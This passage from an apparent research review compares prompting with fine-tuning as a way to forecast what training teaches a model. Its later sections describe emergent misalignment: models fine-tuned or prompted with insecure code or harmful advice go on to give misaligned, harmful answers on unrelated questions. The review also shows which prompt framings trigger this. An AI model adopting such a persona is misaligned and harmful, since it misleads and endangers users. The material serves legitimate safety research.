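The demonstration helps with A and B, so the probing score is 2/3. The training step helps with A and C, so the one-step score is also 2/3. The gradient products average 1, and each product's sign matches the direction of the step's effect. The two scores are equal even though different items benefit, and neither measures the size of the benefit. In this example, the demonstration changes the probabilities much more than the step does.

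The gradient product is a simplified influence function. Influence functions estimate how a trained model's loss on z′ would change if developers retrained it without z. Up to a sign and a constant, the formula is

∇L(z′; θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ)

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes its curvature. For a model with a billion weights, this matrix has 10¹⁸ entries. Researchers therefore approximate it or leave it out, and leaving it out gives the gradient product.

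Even the full formula is only an estimate, because it assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that language models rarely reach one. They removed all the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact from a training corpus, and retrained small models to confirm that those sentences had taught it. Influence functions gave high scores to examples that were relevant on average but did not always contain the construction or fact. Agreement with the gradient product is therefore good evidence about a single training step but weaker evidence about a whole run.

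### Where the agreement breaks

Jiao and colleagues used two small models, Pythia-1b and Llama-3.2-3B, and 100 test items from Alpaca. They drew candidate training examples from Alpaca itself, from plain question answering, from questions about a supplied document, and from the unstructured text used in pretraining. For each source, they ranked the candidates by each score and computed the Spearman correlations between the rankings.

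| Candidates | Model | Probing and gradient product | Probing and one step | One step and gradient product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Pythia | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Alpaca | Llama | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Question answering | Pythia | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Question answering | Llama | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Document questions | Pythia | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Document questions | Llama | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
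| Pretraining text | Pythia | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| Pretraining text | Llama | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.63 |

If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.73 means that two methods put about 77% of pairs of examples in the same order. A correlation of 0.54 means about 69%, and 0.10 means about 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. All the correlations are statistically significant, but with 9,000 candidates even a correlation of 0.03 would be.

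The argument for probing assumes that a demonstration resembles a training step and that the gradient product approximates one. The last column shows that the first assumption fails on unfamiliar data. For Llama, the gradient product agrees with the one-step score at least as well on the other three sources as on Alpaca. For Pythia, the agreement on those sources is 0.65 or above. A poor approximation therefore doesn't explain the gradient product's low correlation with probing.

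Even on Alpaca, probing agrees less with the real step than with the gradient product. This may be because a single step barely changes the probabilities, and the one-step score records only whether each one rose or fell. If that score is just a coarse version of the gradient product, its correlation with probing should be about 0.73 × 0.78 = 0.57 for Pythia and 0.54 × 0.57 = 0.31 for Llama. The measured correlations are close, at 0.61 and 0.36.

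### Similar content and longer prompts

The sources above differ in both format and content, so Jiao and colleagues also varied the two separately. They measured how similar the content was with BertScore, which compares two texts using the internal representations of an older language model. When candidates and test items came from the same task, probing agreed less with the gradient product as the content of the two became less similar. When they came from different tasks, more similar content did not improve the agreement.

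The same test on linear regression used a transformer with 9.5 million parameters, trained on regression examples. Here a task is a list of weights, and content is the direction of an input. Agreement was again high when the candidate and test item had the same weights and their inputs were not too different. In this simpler setting, however, similar inputs could partly make up for different weights.

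The regression experiment also varied the number of demonstrations from 1 to 40, and the agreement broke down as the number grew. Jiao and colleagues suggest that examples may have different effects as a group than they do individually. This is a problem for prompt forecasts, which typically use dozens of demonstrations at once, because a method that ranks single examples well may not predict their combined effect.

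### Fine-tuning on the chosen examples

To test whether the differences in ranking mattered in practice, Jiao and colleagues used both methods to choose training data from Alpaca. They sorted the examples into overlapping groups by probing score, took groups of the same size from the top of the gradient ranking, and fine-tuned Pythia-1b on 700 random examples from each group. The table gives the percentage of 805 test prompts on which a judge model preferred the fine-tuned model's answer to the untuned model's.

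| Probing score of group | Chosen by probing | Chosen by gradient product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 56.7 | 54.5 |
| Above 0.5 | 62.1 | 62.1 |
| Above 0.8 | 61.4 | 64.0 |
| Above 0.85 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| Above 0.9 | 51.8 | 56.0 |

The two methods perform about equally well. Sampling error alone is nearly two points for each figure, so most of the gaps between them could be chance. Probing took 10 GPU hours to score all of Alpaca, compared with 90 for the gradient product, but the computation it needs grows with the number of test items. *Small Language Model as Data Prospector for Large Language Model* (2024) calculates that Li and colleagues' original procedure, with 1,000 test items, needs about 52 million model runs to score Alpaca.

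In the bottom row, the examples with the highest probing scores produced a worse model than those with the lowest, so the scores should not be read too literally. This may be because the highest-scoring examples resemble each other, which gives a model trained only on them too little variety. Scoring each example separately cannot detect this similarity.

### Newer ways of scoring instruction data

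Recent methods have improved on the original score. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*, turned it around. They put trusted examples in the prompt and measured how much these lowered the loss on the candidate:

score = ℓ(y | x; θ) − ℓ(y | x, trusted examples; θ)

For an ideal Bayesian learner, the direction would make no difference, because two pieces of evidence raise each other's log probability by the same amount. Language models are not ideal Bayesian learners, and the reversed score beat the one-shot version in nearly all comparisons. It performed about as well as two gradient-based methods and added only about 1.5% to training time.

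Ranking examples can help a lot when the training data is bad. Zhang and colleagues corrupted the worked solutions to 40% of the problems in a school mathematics dataset. After ordinary fine-tuning on this data, Llama-3-8B had an accuracy of 52.8%. Giving more weight to examples with high scores raised its accuracy to 80.0%, close to the 81.9% from the uncorrupted data.

Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, returned to using the candidate as the demonstration, but took account of how much it helps. They start from a measure of difficulty, the perplexity of a response given its instruction divided by its perplexity without one. Perplexity is lower when a model finds text more predictable. The in-context influence of candidate a on another example b, called a probe, is the resulting fall in difficulty:

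ICI(a → b) = difficulty of b − difficulty of b with a in the prompt

If a response has a perplexity of 10 alone and 6 after its instruction, its difficulty is 0.6. A demonstration that lowers the 6 to 5 therefore has an influence of 0.1. The final score averages this over a set B of probes, with a weight for distance:

wICI(a) = (1/|B|) Σ ((1 − cos(a, b)) / 2) · ICI(a → b)

Here cos(a, b) measures how similar the two instructions are. An influence of 0.1 on a probe contributes 0.02 before averaging if the similarity is 0.6, and 0.04 if it is 0.2. The method therefore favors examples that help with less similar questions. It also skips candidates that are too similar to ones already chosen, to keep the selection varied.

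Han and Huang trained models on 10% of the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset, and these outperformed models trained on all of it. Their win rate on test prompts exceeded their loss rate by 21.5 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26.1 for Mistral 7B. But selecting data by difficulty, without demonstrations, gave margins of 19.8 and 24.8 points, and did slightly better than Han and Huang's method in one of two tests on another dataset. Most of the improvement over the full dataset therefore doesn't depend on any similarity between prompting and training.

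The probes also limit what the method can detect. Han and Huang choose them from the candidate's nearest neighbors in the dataset, so even the more distant ones are fairly close to the candidate. They then test the trained models on helpfulness, knowledge and reasoning, including a separate set of medical exams, but not on refusals, safety or misalignment.

### Whether the ranking extends to side effects

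Success at choosing helpful data doesn't show that prompting can predict side effects. The selection methods are used to find examples that improve a behavior the developer wants and can specify with test items. Side effects are by definition out-of-domain, where Jiao and colleagues found that probing and training disagree.

Gradients seem to carry some information about which training examples cause misalignment. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 on bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to a broad set of questions were misaligned. Retraining without a random fifth of the data made little difference. Removing the fifth with the highest influence scores lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest raised it to almost 55%. A simple gradient similarity score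 worked nearly as well as a method that approximates the Hessian.

In a similar comparison, *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) found that gradient methods remained the most reliable when the training data was very different from the test questions, while faster methods based on activations became less reliable. But the benchmark *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which did not include in-context probing, found that gradient methods became much worse at picking out unsafe training examples when the data also contained safe replies to similar requests.

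The influence scores for bad advice were also not forecasts, because Paulo and colleagues computed them from the misaligned answers of a model they had already fine-tuned. They found that an example's influence often depends on the model. On car advice, the correlations between different models' scores were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and on the other two datasets some were negative. The correlations between two training runs of the same model were 0.75 to 0.85. A developer who ranks examples by prompting should therefore prompt the model that is due for fine-tuning rather than a cheaper substitute.

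The low out-of-domain correlations may nevertheless understate how well prompting forecasts fine-tuning. Pretraining text followed by an instruction is an odd prompt, whereas bad medical advice and an unrelated question can share a format. A forecast also concerns a whole dataset, so prompting might rank individual examples badly and still correctly predict that together they make a model more harmful. A direct test of the ranking would use each piece of bad advice as a demonstration, score it by how much it raises the likelihood of harmful answers to unrelated questions, and then retrain the model without the highest-scoring examples.

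## Invented facts and formal languages: the two kinds of learning generalize differently

Researchers can use invented facts to compare learning from a prompt with learning from fine-tuning, because a model cannot have known those facts beforehand. Prompted models are usually better at drawing conclusions from facts stated in the data, while fine-tuned models can be better at picking up a pattern that is spread over thousands of examples and not stated in any of them.

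### From A to B but not back

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about made-up celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The sentences put the name first for 30 facts and the description first for another 30, with 30 wordings of each fact. They then asked the model about the facts in both directions. For comparison, they put one sentence in the untuned model's prompt, along with three worked examples of the task, and asked for the fact in reverse. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the largest GPT-3 model.

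| Order in the sentence | Fine-tuned, same order | Fine-tuned, reverse order | Sentence in prompt, reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 | 100 |

When asked who directed the film, the fine-tuned model was no more likely to name Barrington than a random celebrity from the dataset. Expanding the dataset to 40,000 documents did not help a smaller GPT-3 model, which still scored 0% on reversed questions. The same problem may affect facts that models learn before fine-tuning. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

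Berglund and colleagues suggest that this happens because gradient descent optimizes only the direction it is trained on. Training on "A is B" raises p(B | A), the probability of B after A. The reverse question depends on p(A | B), which does not appear in that part of the loss. A person who learns one direction usually knows the other too, but a network computes the two separately, so training on one need not change the other.

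Later fixes are consistent with this explanation. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that such methods work only if training makes the model predict A as well as B. Even then, the model seems to store the two directions as separate entries.

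### Whole datasets in the prompt

Language models can easily reverse a single sentence in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They put whole training sets in the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and compared the results with those of fine-tuning on the same data.

In the first test, which used the 3,600-document celebrity dataset, the model chose each name from four options. It was right nearly every time with the data in its prompt, close to chance without the data, and almost always wrong after fine-tuning. The correct names had never appeared at the end of a training sentence, and the fine-tuned model always preferred names that had. A forecast based on prompting would therefore have gotten even the direction of the change wrong, predicting a large rise in accuracy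 when training caused a fall.

The other datasets used nonsense words, so the model's existing knowledge couldn't help. One contained a hundred comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated with ten different openings. The model then had to decide whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Prompting again gave better results than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin, perhaps partly because of the nonsense words. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the prompted model became much less accurate on that dataset too.

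Another dataset had 69 syllogisms. For example, "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" imply that all troff are yomp. The fine-tuned model scored somewhat above chance, and the prompted model did much better. The researchers think the fine-tuned model's score could come from word association. A model that has often seen X with Y and Y with Z may assign a high probability to a sentence linking X to Z without following the logic. This shortcut fails for most forms of syllogism, including many with "some" in place of "all".

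The largest dataset was a small encyclopedia of 2,200 articles about 110 categories of animals and objects. The relations it described came from the real world, but the nouns, verbs and adjectives were nonsense words. Dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". Prompting did better than fine-tuning overall, especially on reversals and syllogisms. Neither method did well when the articles gave only one fact about a category, such as that gruds are abmes, and the model had to infer the rest.

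Fine-tuning produced some correct reversals in this dataset. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model inferred them from related facts. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may not be able to reverse that sentence, but if it has also learned that eagles have wings, it can guess that eagles are birds. The reversal curse is therefore strongest for isolated facts. Real fine-tuning data often includes several related facts about a subject, so a prompt forecast should overestimate how well the fine-tuned model makes these inferences by less than the celebrity experiment suggests.

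The advantage of prompting also depends on the model. On some of the encyclopedia tests, including syllogisms, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse with the data in its prompt than after fine-tuning.

### Why training misses what a prompt supplies

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) propose a general explanation in *Latent learning*. They argue that training teaches a model the information its training task requires, in a form suited to that task. Other conclusions that follow from the same text remain latent, meaning the model could draw them if it had the text in its context but does not store them.

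Their clearest test used codebooks, each mapping 40 input symbols to output symbols. The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch on documents that listed a codebook's pairs, encoded a message with it, or did both. For some codebooks, they left certain pairs out of every encoded message. The trained model could recite the omitted pairs from memory, and it could use them to encode messages when the codebook's list was in its prompt. Without the list, it got almost none of these messages right, even though it had learned both the pairs and how to encode.

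The gap also appears with more realistic facts. For *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) wrote 75 plausible news items, each with five questions about its consequences. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and one question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 7 × 4 = 28. Qwen 2.5 models with at least 3 billion parameters usually answered such questions correctly when the news was in the prompt, but did poorly after plain fine-tuning on it. The two smallest models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, struggled even with the news in the prompt.

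Rewriting the training data can close much of this gap. Park and colleagues had each model write questions about the news and answer them with the news in its prompt, then fine-tuned it on the questions and answers. In mathematics and coding, the larger models did almost as well after this training as with the news in their prompts. In a similar experiment, Lampinen and colleagues added a model's own in-context inferences to its training data, and fine-tuning then often gave better results than prompting. A prompt forecast should therefore overshoot less if the training data already spells out the consequences of its facts.

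The order of the text within each example matters too. When Park and colleagues placed the news before the questions and answers in the training examples, the models learned almost nothing from them. This is because the gradient for a correct word is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. If the answer has a probability of 0.1 without the news and 0.98 with it, adding the news reduces this factor from 0.9 to 0.02. Many textbooks and manuals also state a fact before using it. A model can use the fact when such a document is in its prompt, so a prompt forecast could greatly overestimate what the model will learn from training on the document.

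### An invented grammar

Experiments with invented facts test what a model can conclude, but fine-tuning data also teaches form and style. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies this with formal languages, sets of strings defined by exact rules. In one of the paper's grammars, a certain block has three parts: 31 or 123, 65 or 645, and 987 or 87. The first two parts can come in either order, but the third always comes last, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible blocks. For example, 653187 is a valid block, but 653188 is not. Full strings combine several blocks according to further rules.

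The researchers gave 18 open models between 1 and 1,024 strings, either in the prompt or as training data. They then measured how well each model's probabilities separated new valid strings from strings with a single error, using AUROC (0.5 is chance). For a fair comparison, they used the best training length for fine-tuning and the best number of repetitions for prompting.

On new strings from the same language, fine-tuning beat prompting for most models, and its advantage grew with the number of examples. With enough strings, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. Prompting scores varied much more, with averages for up to 32 examples ranging from 0.59 for the Llama 3 family to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. In a few models, including Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, prompting came close to fine-tuning.

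Ghosh and colleagues then tested the models on five related languages, in which they had changed between one and five grammar rules. Prompting and fine-tuning did about equally well, but both generalized only to the closest language. They performed similarly on the more distant languages mostly because both failed, which is weaker evidence for forecasting than if prompting had predicted an unexpected generalization.

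The tie may not hold for natural language. On a standard test of whether one sentence implies another, Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning generalized better than prompting, although they suspect that some models had seen the data before. In an earlier study, *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of a task and tested it on different datasets for the same task. The fine-tuned model did worse than the prompted one at writing summaries and questions, but as well or better at classification. The prompts contained at most seven demonstrations, so the comparison is weak evidence about longer prompts.

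Similar average scores can hide differences on individual strings. Ghosh and colleagues therefore checked whether the same strings were easy or hard for both methods, by correlating the two methods' losses across the test strings. The correlations were positive but below 0.8, so one method's losses always left more than a third of the variation in the other's unexplained. The correlations also tended to fall as the number of examples grew, and the methods were most alike when both had learned the language only partly. Jiao, Gao and colleagues saw something similar in regression, where the agreement between probing and gradients broke down as they added demonstrations. A prompt forecast may therefore be a better guide to brief training than to a full run.

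Prompted models were also sensitive to the symbols in the strings. Switching between digits, letters and rare tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) affected prompting more than switching grammars did, and the rarest tokens gave the worst results. The choice of symbols affected fine-tuning much less. Together with the effect of nonsense names, this suggests that prompt forecasts will be less reliable for datasets full of product codes or in-house jargon.

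### A city identified by its distances

In the experiments with facts, prompting usually led to more inferences than training. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) found the opposite when the conclusion depended on many separate examples. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on questions about five cities known only by labels such as "City 50337". Each example gave the rough distance or compass direction between one of these cities and another place, usually a known city at least 2,000 kilometers away. None of the 25,225 examples named the hidden cities, which included Paris and Tokyo.

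When asked which city a label stood for, the fine-tuned models were right 56% of the time on average. They could also use the answer to choose a common food of the city from a list whose other foods came from nearby countries, giving the right option an average probability of 57%. Treutlein and colleagues call this inductive out-of-context reasoning. It is inductive because the model has to combine many observations, and out-of-context because none of them are in the prompt when it answers.

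The researchers gave untuned GPT-3.5 the same kind of examples in its prompt, in sets of 10, 100 and 200. It did no better than its baseline at identifying the cities. Prompting also essentially failed at two other tasks, estimating the bias of a coin from single flips and working out hidden binary values from sums. It had some success when the model had to describe an arithmetic function from pairs of inputs and outputs, but fine-tuning still worked better.

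A shortage of examples probably does not explain these failures. Three exact distances are enough to fix a point on the globe, so even ten rough ones should narrow a city's location considerably. Going from 10 to 200 examples brought little or no improvement. The researchers did not let the model reason step by step before answering, and without that reasoning it seems to have been unable to combine the distances. The stronger GPT-4o did better from a prompt, but not as well as fine-tuned models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are old, and a current model that could reason at length might well identify Paris from ten distances.

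Treutlein and colleagues add that they chose their tasks to show what fine-tuning can do and did not try to improve the prompts. The fine-tuned models were unreliable too. When the hidden city was Ankara, they tended to answer Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities, so the researchers used only large, famous cities in the main experiment. This kind of inference seems to work best when the model already finds the answer likely.

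In the function task, the model was trained to predict outputs from inputs, but it could also work in reverse to some extent. Given an output, it assigned an average probability of 0.60 to a correct input, compared with a baseline of 0.11. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse doesn't apply here because the model had learned a simple rule, such as adding 14, and could already invert such rules.

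The results for the city and the celebrities may differ because only the city's hidden identity helps lower the training loss. Treating City 50337 as Paris improves the model's predictions on thousands of examples at once, so gradient descent pushes the model strongly toward that connection. Knowing who directed "A Journey Through Time" doesn't help the model predict the film's title after the director's name. This fits the argument in *Latent learning* that models learn what their training task requires, although neither experiment tested it directly.

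### When the dataset does not fit in the prompt

Fine-tuning datasets are often too large to put in a prompt. Ten thousand conversations of 500 words each come to five million words, which would not fit in a million-token context window (the most text a model can process at once). Treutlein and colleagues used up to 32,000 relevant training examples on one task but at most 200 in a prompt. Ghosh and colleagues limited part of their comparison to 32 strings because more would not fit in some models' context windows.

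A small sample can leave out the part of the dataset that matters. If 1% of the examples are harmful, a random sample of 30 has about a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of containing none of them. Even a sample of 200 misses them all about 13% of the time. Repeating the forecast with fresh samples makes it more likely that some prompts will include a harmful example, but harmless examples will usually outnumber it.

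Some patterns also need a minimum amount of data to learn. In one version of the coin task, the model had to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. After ten flips, the best possible guess is right only about 65% of the time. Treutlein and colleagues calculate that 90% confidence requires at least 122 flips. GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned on many more flips than that, and it assigned probabilities that correctly separated the two coins in 22 of 24 training runs.

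A longer prompt does not always help. *MatheMagic* (2025) tested how well models infer altered rules of arithmetic from up to 512 examples. GPT-5 improved steadily and leveled off at about 32 examples. Llama 3 8B reached 32.7% accuracy but fell sharply beyond 128 examples. Lampinen and colleagues saw similar interference in long prompts, and for their largest datasets they used only one document in eight. They could do this because the documents repeated many facts. Sampling the same way from a dataset that states each fact once would lose most of the facts.

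Training can also repeat the same example many times, which a prompt cannot easily imitate. When Ghosh and colleagues repeated the strings in a prompt, results got worse, partly because the copies took up space that new strings could have used. Lampinen and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning at different dataset sizes on a made-up procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. Prompting did better with a handful of examples but improved little with more, while fine-tuning improved steadily. A forecast made with 30 demonstrations might therefore be too high for a model trained on 30 examples and too low for one trained on 30,000.

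### Overprediction and underprediction

These results suggest that prompt forecasts make two opposite errors. One is that they overpredict inferences from stated facts. Suppose a company trains a support model on sentences that each name a product and then its secret supplier. The untuned model, with those sentences in its prompt, could list every product from a given supplier, which looks like a serious leak. The fine-tuned model might reveal the supplier when asked about a product, but probably could not produce the list.

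Prompt forecasts can also underpredict what a model infers from scattered evidence. Treutlein and colleagues were concerned about developers who remove a dangerous fact from training data but leave indirect clues to it in many documents. A model trained on all of those documents might recover the fact, even if a model prompted with a few dozen of them does not. The researchers doubt that the models they tested could recover a fact this way from realistic training data.

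A developer can get some idea of which error to expect by asking whether a conclusion would help the model predict the responses in the dataset. If it would help with many of them, training may teach it even when a prompt does not. If it follows from the data but helps predict none of the responses, a prompt is likely to exaggerate it. The bird dataset seems to fit the first case, because a nineteenth-century speaker would be more likely to use all the old-fashioned names. But adopting a persona is different from inferring a fact, and none of these experiments measured persona changes.

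The untuned model's activations may indicate more directly how fine-tuning will generalize. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, built new relations out of ones that models already knew, using arbitrary labels such as animals. For example, they might teach a model to answer "crab" for Paris and check whether it also answered "crab" for Munich. Across 11 models and 70 relations, this generalization depended strongly on how well a simple linear formula could recover the original relation from the model's activations before fine-tuning. The model's accuracy on the original relation did not account for the result. A model may therefore answer questions about a relation correctly when prompted and still fail to generalize new training to similar cases.

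The two errors go in opposite directions, so multiplying every prompt forecast by the same factor cannot correct both. The errors can also cause the forecasts to rank datasets in the wrong order. For example, a dataset of isolated facts could look riskier in a prompt than one with thousands of weak clues, even though training on the clues would change the model more.

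## Harmful advice and insecure code: emergent misalignment in the prompt and in the weights

A few harmful answers in a prompt can make some untuned models give harmful advice on unrelated subjects, much as fine-tuning on such answers does. Other models are unaffected by such prompts but become misaligned when fine-tuned on the same kind of data. So if prompting a model with examples from a dataset has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the dataset is safe to train on.

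### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 using a programming dataset. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset as 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a response that contains a security flaw. The users don't ask for the flaws, and the responses don't mention them.

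After fine-tuning on these pairs, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. But Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley's group picked those eight questions after the fact because they showed interesting behavior. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. The second result suggested that training on flawed code is harmful mainly because of what the code implies about its author's intentions. However, *Conditional misalignment* reports that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version does misbehave when test questions contain cues from the training prompts.

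The effect varies a good deal between models. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained four large models on insecure code and had GPT-4o score the alignment of their answers from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1's average fell from 93 to 42 and GPT-4o's from 93 to 68, while the two Qwen models' averages fell by 32 and 35 points. Training on secure code did not lower the GPT models' scores but lowered the Qwen models' by 11 and 5 points, so fine-tuning itself caused some of the Qwen models' decline. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned in both training runs, and those two each had more than 200 billion parameters.

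A prompt forecast's accuracy also depends on when in training the model is tested. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-code task by step 8 of about 40 and was not yet significantly misaligned, but its alignment then fell sharply. The forecast would be the same for both stages, so it must be wrong about one of them.

### Bad advice

Models trained on insecure code sometimes answer ordinary questions incoherently, which makes misalignment hard to measure. Edward Turner and colleagues addressed this with datasets that pair everyday questions about medicine, finance and extreme sports with harmful answers. Language models wrote these answers, as Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Emergent Mirage*.

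*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) fine-tuned four models on each of the three new datasets, and every model became misaligned each time, including one whose earlier training was meant to make it better aligned. Wang and colleagues made similar data in eight fields, from law to car maintenance, and the data from every field misaligned GPT-4o more than insecure code did. They attribute the difference to how they generated the advice rather than to anything special about code. Subtly wrong answers, which are harder for a person checking the data to catch, had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

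Adding harmless training data can suppress the effect or hide it. *Activation Oracles* (2025) mixed each of the three advice datasets with an equal amount of ordinary chat and trained two small models on the mixtures. Only one of the six combinations, Qwen3-8B with financial advice, produced significant misalignment, at 18%. In *Conditional misalignment*, GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions. With a system prompt to format answers as Python strings, the rate was 25%.

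This is a problem for prompt forecasts because the demonstrations themselves strongly evoke the training data. With a diluted dataset, a prompted model might therefore misbehave on plain questions that the fine-tuned model would answer safely.

### The same answers as demonstrations and as documents

Liu and colleagues ran the most careful study of emergent misalignment from a prompt. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight harmful answers at a time, followed by one of their 64 test questions. They drew ten separate sets of eight from Turner's financial data and ten from the sports data. In one condition, the answers appeared as demonstrations, each after the question it answered. In the other, the same answers appeared word for word as documents to consult, without the questions.

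With financial advice, 30.6% of Gemini's answers were misaligned after demonstrations and 0.6% after documents. With sports advice, the rates were 32.3% and 0.8%. The gaps were almost as large on the 35 questions unrelated to money, risk or health, so the model was not just repeating bad advice on the same subjects. Human raters who did not know which condition an answer came from found about the same difference.

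All 20 sets produced a gap in the same direction, but its size varied widely. In finance, it ranged from 11 to 41 points. Two developers using the same model and dataset could therefore get results that differ by a factor of nearly four if each ran the forecast with a single random sample of eight.

Adding demonstrations to the prompt may make the forecast worse. In a smaller test with one set of financial examples, Gemini's misalignment rate was about 40% with two to eight demonstrations but only 8% with 64, as it began to refuse more often. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, by contrast, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models usually became more misaligned as they fitted the harmful data more closely. Because the prompting test used only one set of examples, it cannot separate the effect of the number of demonstrations from the effect of their content.

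### Why an instruction to continue matters

Unlike documents, demonstrations have a question-and-answer layout, lack a heading that presents them as reference material, and end with an empty space for the model's own answer. Liu and colleagues separated these features by giving Gemini the same eight financial answers in different formats.

| Presentation of the harmful answers | Misaligned answers (%) |
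|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5 |
| Documents | 0.0 |
| Documents without a heading | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers labeled as bad examples | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers labeled as case reports | 0.8 |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9 |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue in the same manner | 52.3 |
| Documents, with the same instruction | 68.0 |

The effect depended on whether the prompt presented the answers as behavior to continue. The layout and the heading made almost no difference. Documents had an effect only when an explicit instruction presented their answers this way.

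When Liu and colleagues kept the instruction but replaced the harmful documents with safe ones of matching length, the model gave no misaligned answers. Broad misalignment in this model therefore required both harmful content and something that led the model to continue it. In ordinary demonstrations, the repeated pattern and the empty space at the end seem to have that effect.

A model can't avoid continuing the pattern in the examples it is fine-tuned on, because each gradient step makes those responses more likely. When forecasting with prompts, this is a better reason to use demonstrations instead of documents than the fact that demonstrations resemble the training data.

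It is less clear whether they should also add the instruction. It might bring the prompt closer to training, but a model that follows instructions well might then look misaligned even if training on the data would barely change it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following could explain their result. They did no fine-tuning, so they have no trained model against which to compare the 37.5% and 68% forecasts.

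The format of the demonstrations can greatly change how much misalignment a developer sees. With a chat model, the most natural format is to present the training pairs as earlier turns of the conversation, since the harmful answers then appear as the model's own. When Gemini was tested this way, without the instruction, on 35 new questions written to bring out character traits, it gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time for finance and 1.0% for sports. When the pairs appeared as demonstrations inside a single message, it gave misaligned answers to the same questions 53% to 68% of the time.

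Adding the instruction to the conversation raised Gemini's rates to about 50%. Its rates were similar whether the harmful answers came from its own earlier turns or from an external tool. The source made a large difference for xAI's Grok 4.1, whose rates were 35% for finance and 19% for sports when the answers were its own, but below 2% when they came from a tool.

### Models that resist the prompt

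Gemini was unusually susceptible. Financial demonstrations produced misaligned answers 10.9% of the time in Grok 4.1 and 1.6% in Kimi K2.5, while documents produced them 0% and 0.8% of the time, respectively. Liu and colleagues saw no misaligned answers from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5, but they collected only 32 answers per condition from these models, and zero in 32 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

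Qwen2.5 models with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters gave no misaligned answers after eight financial demonstrations, and the largest gave none even after 128. Most of the open models refused to answer or became incoherent when the prompt contained many reckless examples.

The kind of data also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein summarize an earlier study by Nikita Afonin and colleagues, who found misalignment rates of 2% to 17% after demonstrations of bad medical or security advice, but zero after insecure code. The Gemini results show that emergent misalignment can appear in context, so the zero rate for insecure code doesn't establish that it requires fine-tuning. But they don't show that it generally appears in context either. Studies that find an effect differ from those that find none in data, framing and model, and any of these differences can be enough to reduce the rate to zero.

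### How closely the comparisons match

None of the main comparisons uses the same model, dataset and test questions for both prompting and fine-tuning.

The closest comparison between prompting and fine-tuning uses Qwen2.5-14B. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned it on Turner's risky financial advice and saw a large jump in misaligned answers to eight harmless questions. Liu and colleagues prompted the same model with samples of the same kind of advice and saw none. Zhang and colleagues provide a similar comparison for Qwen2.5-32B, which also became misaligned from fine-tuning but not from prompting.

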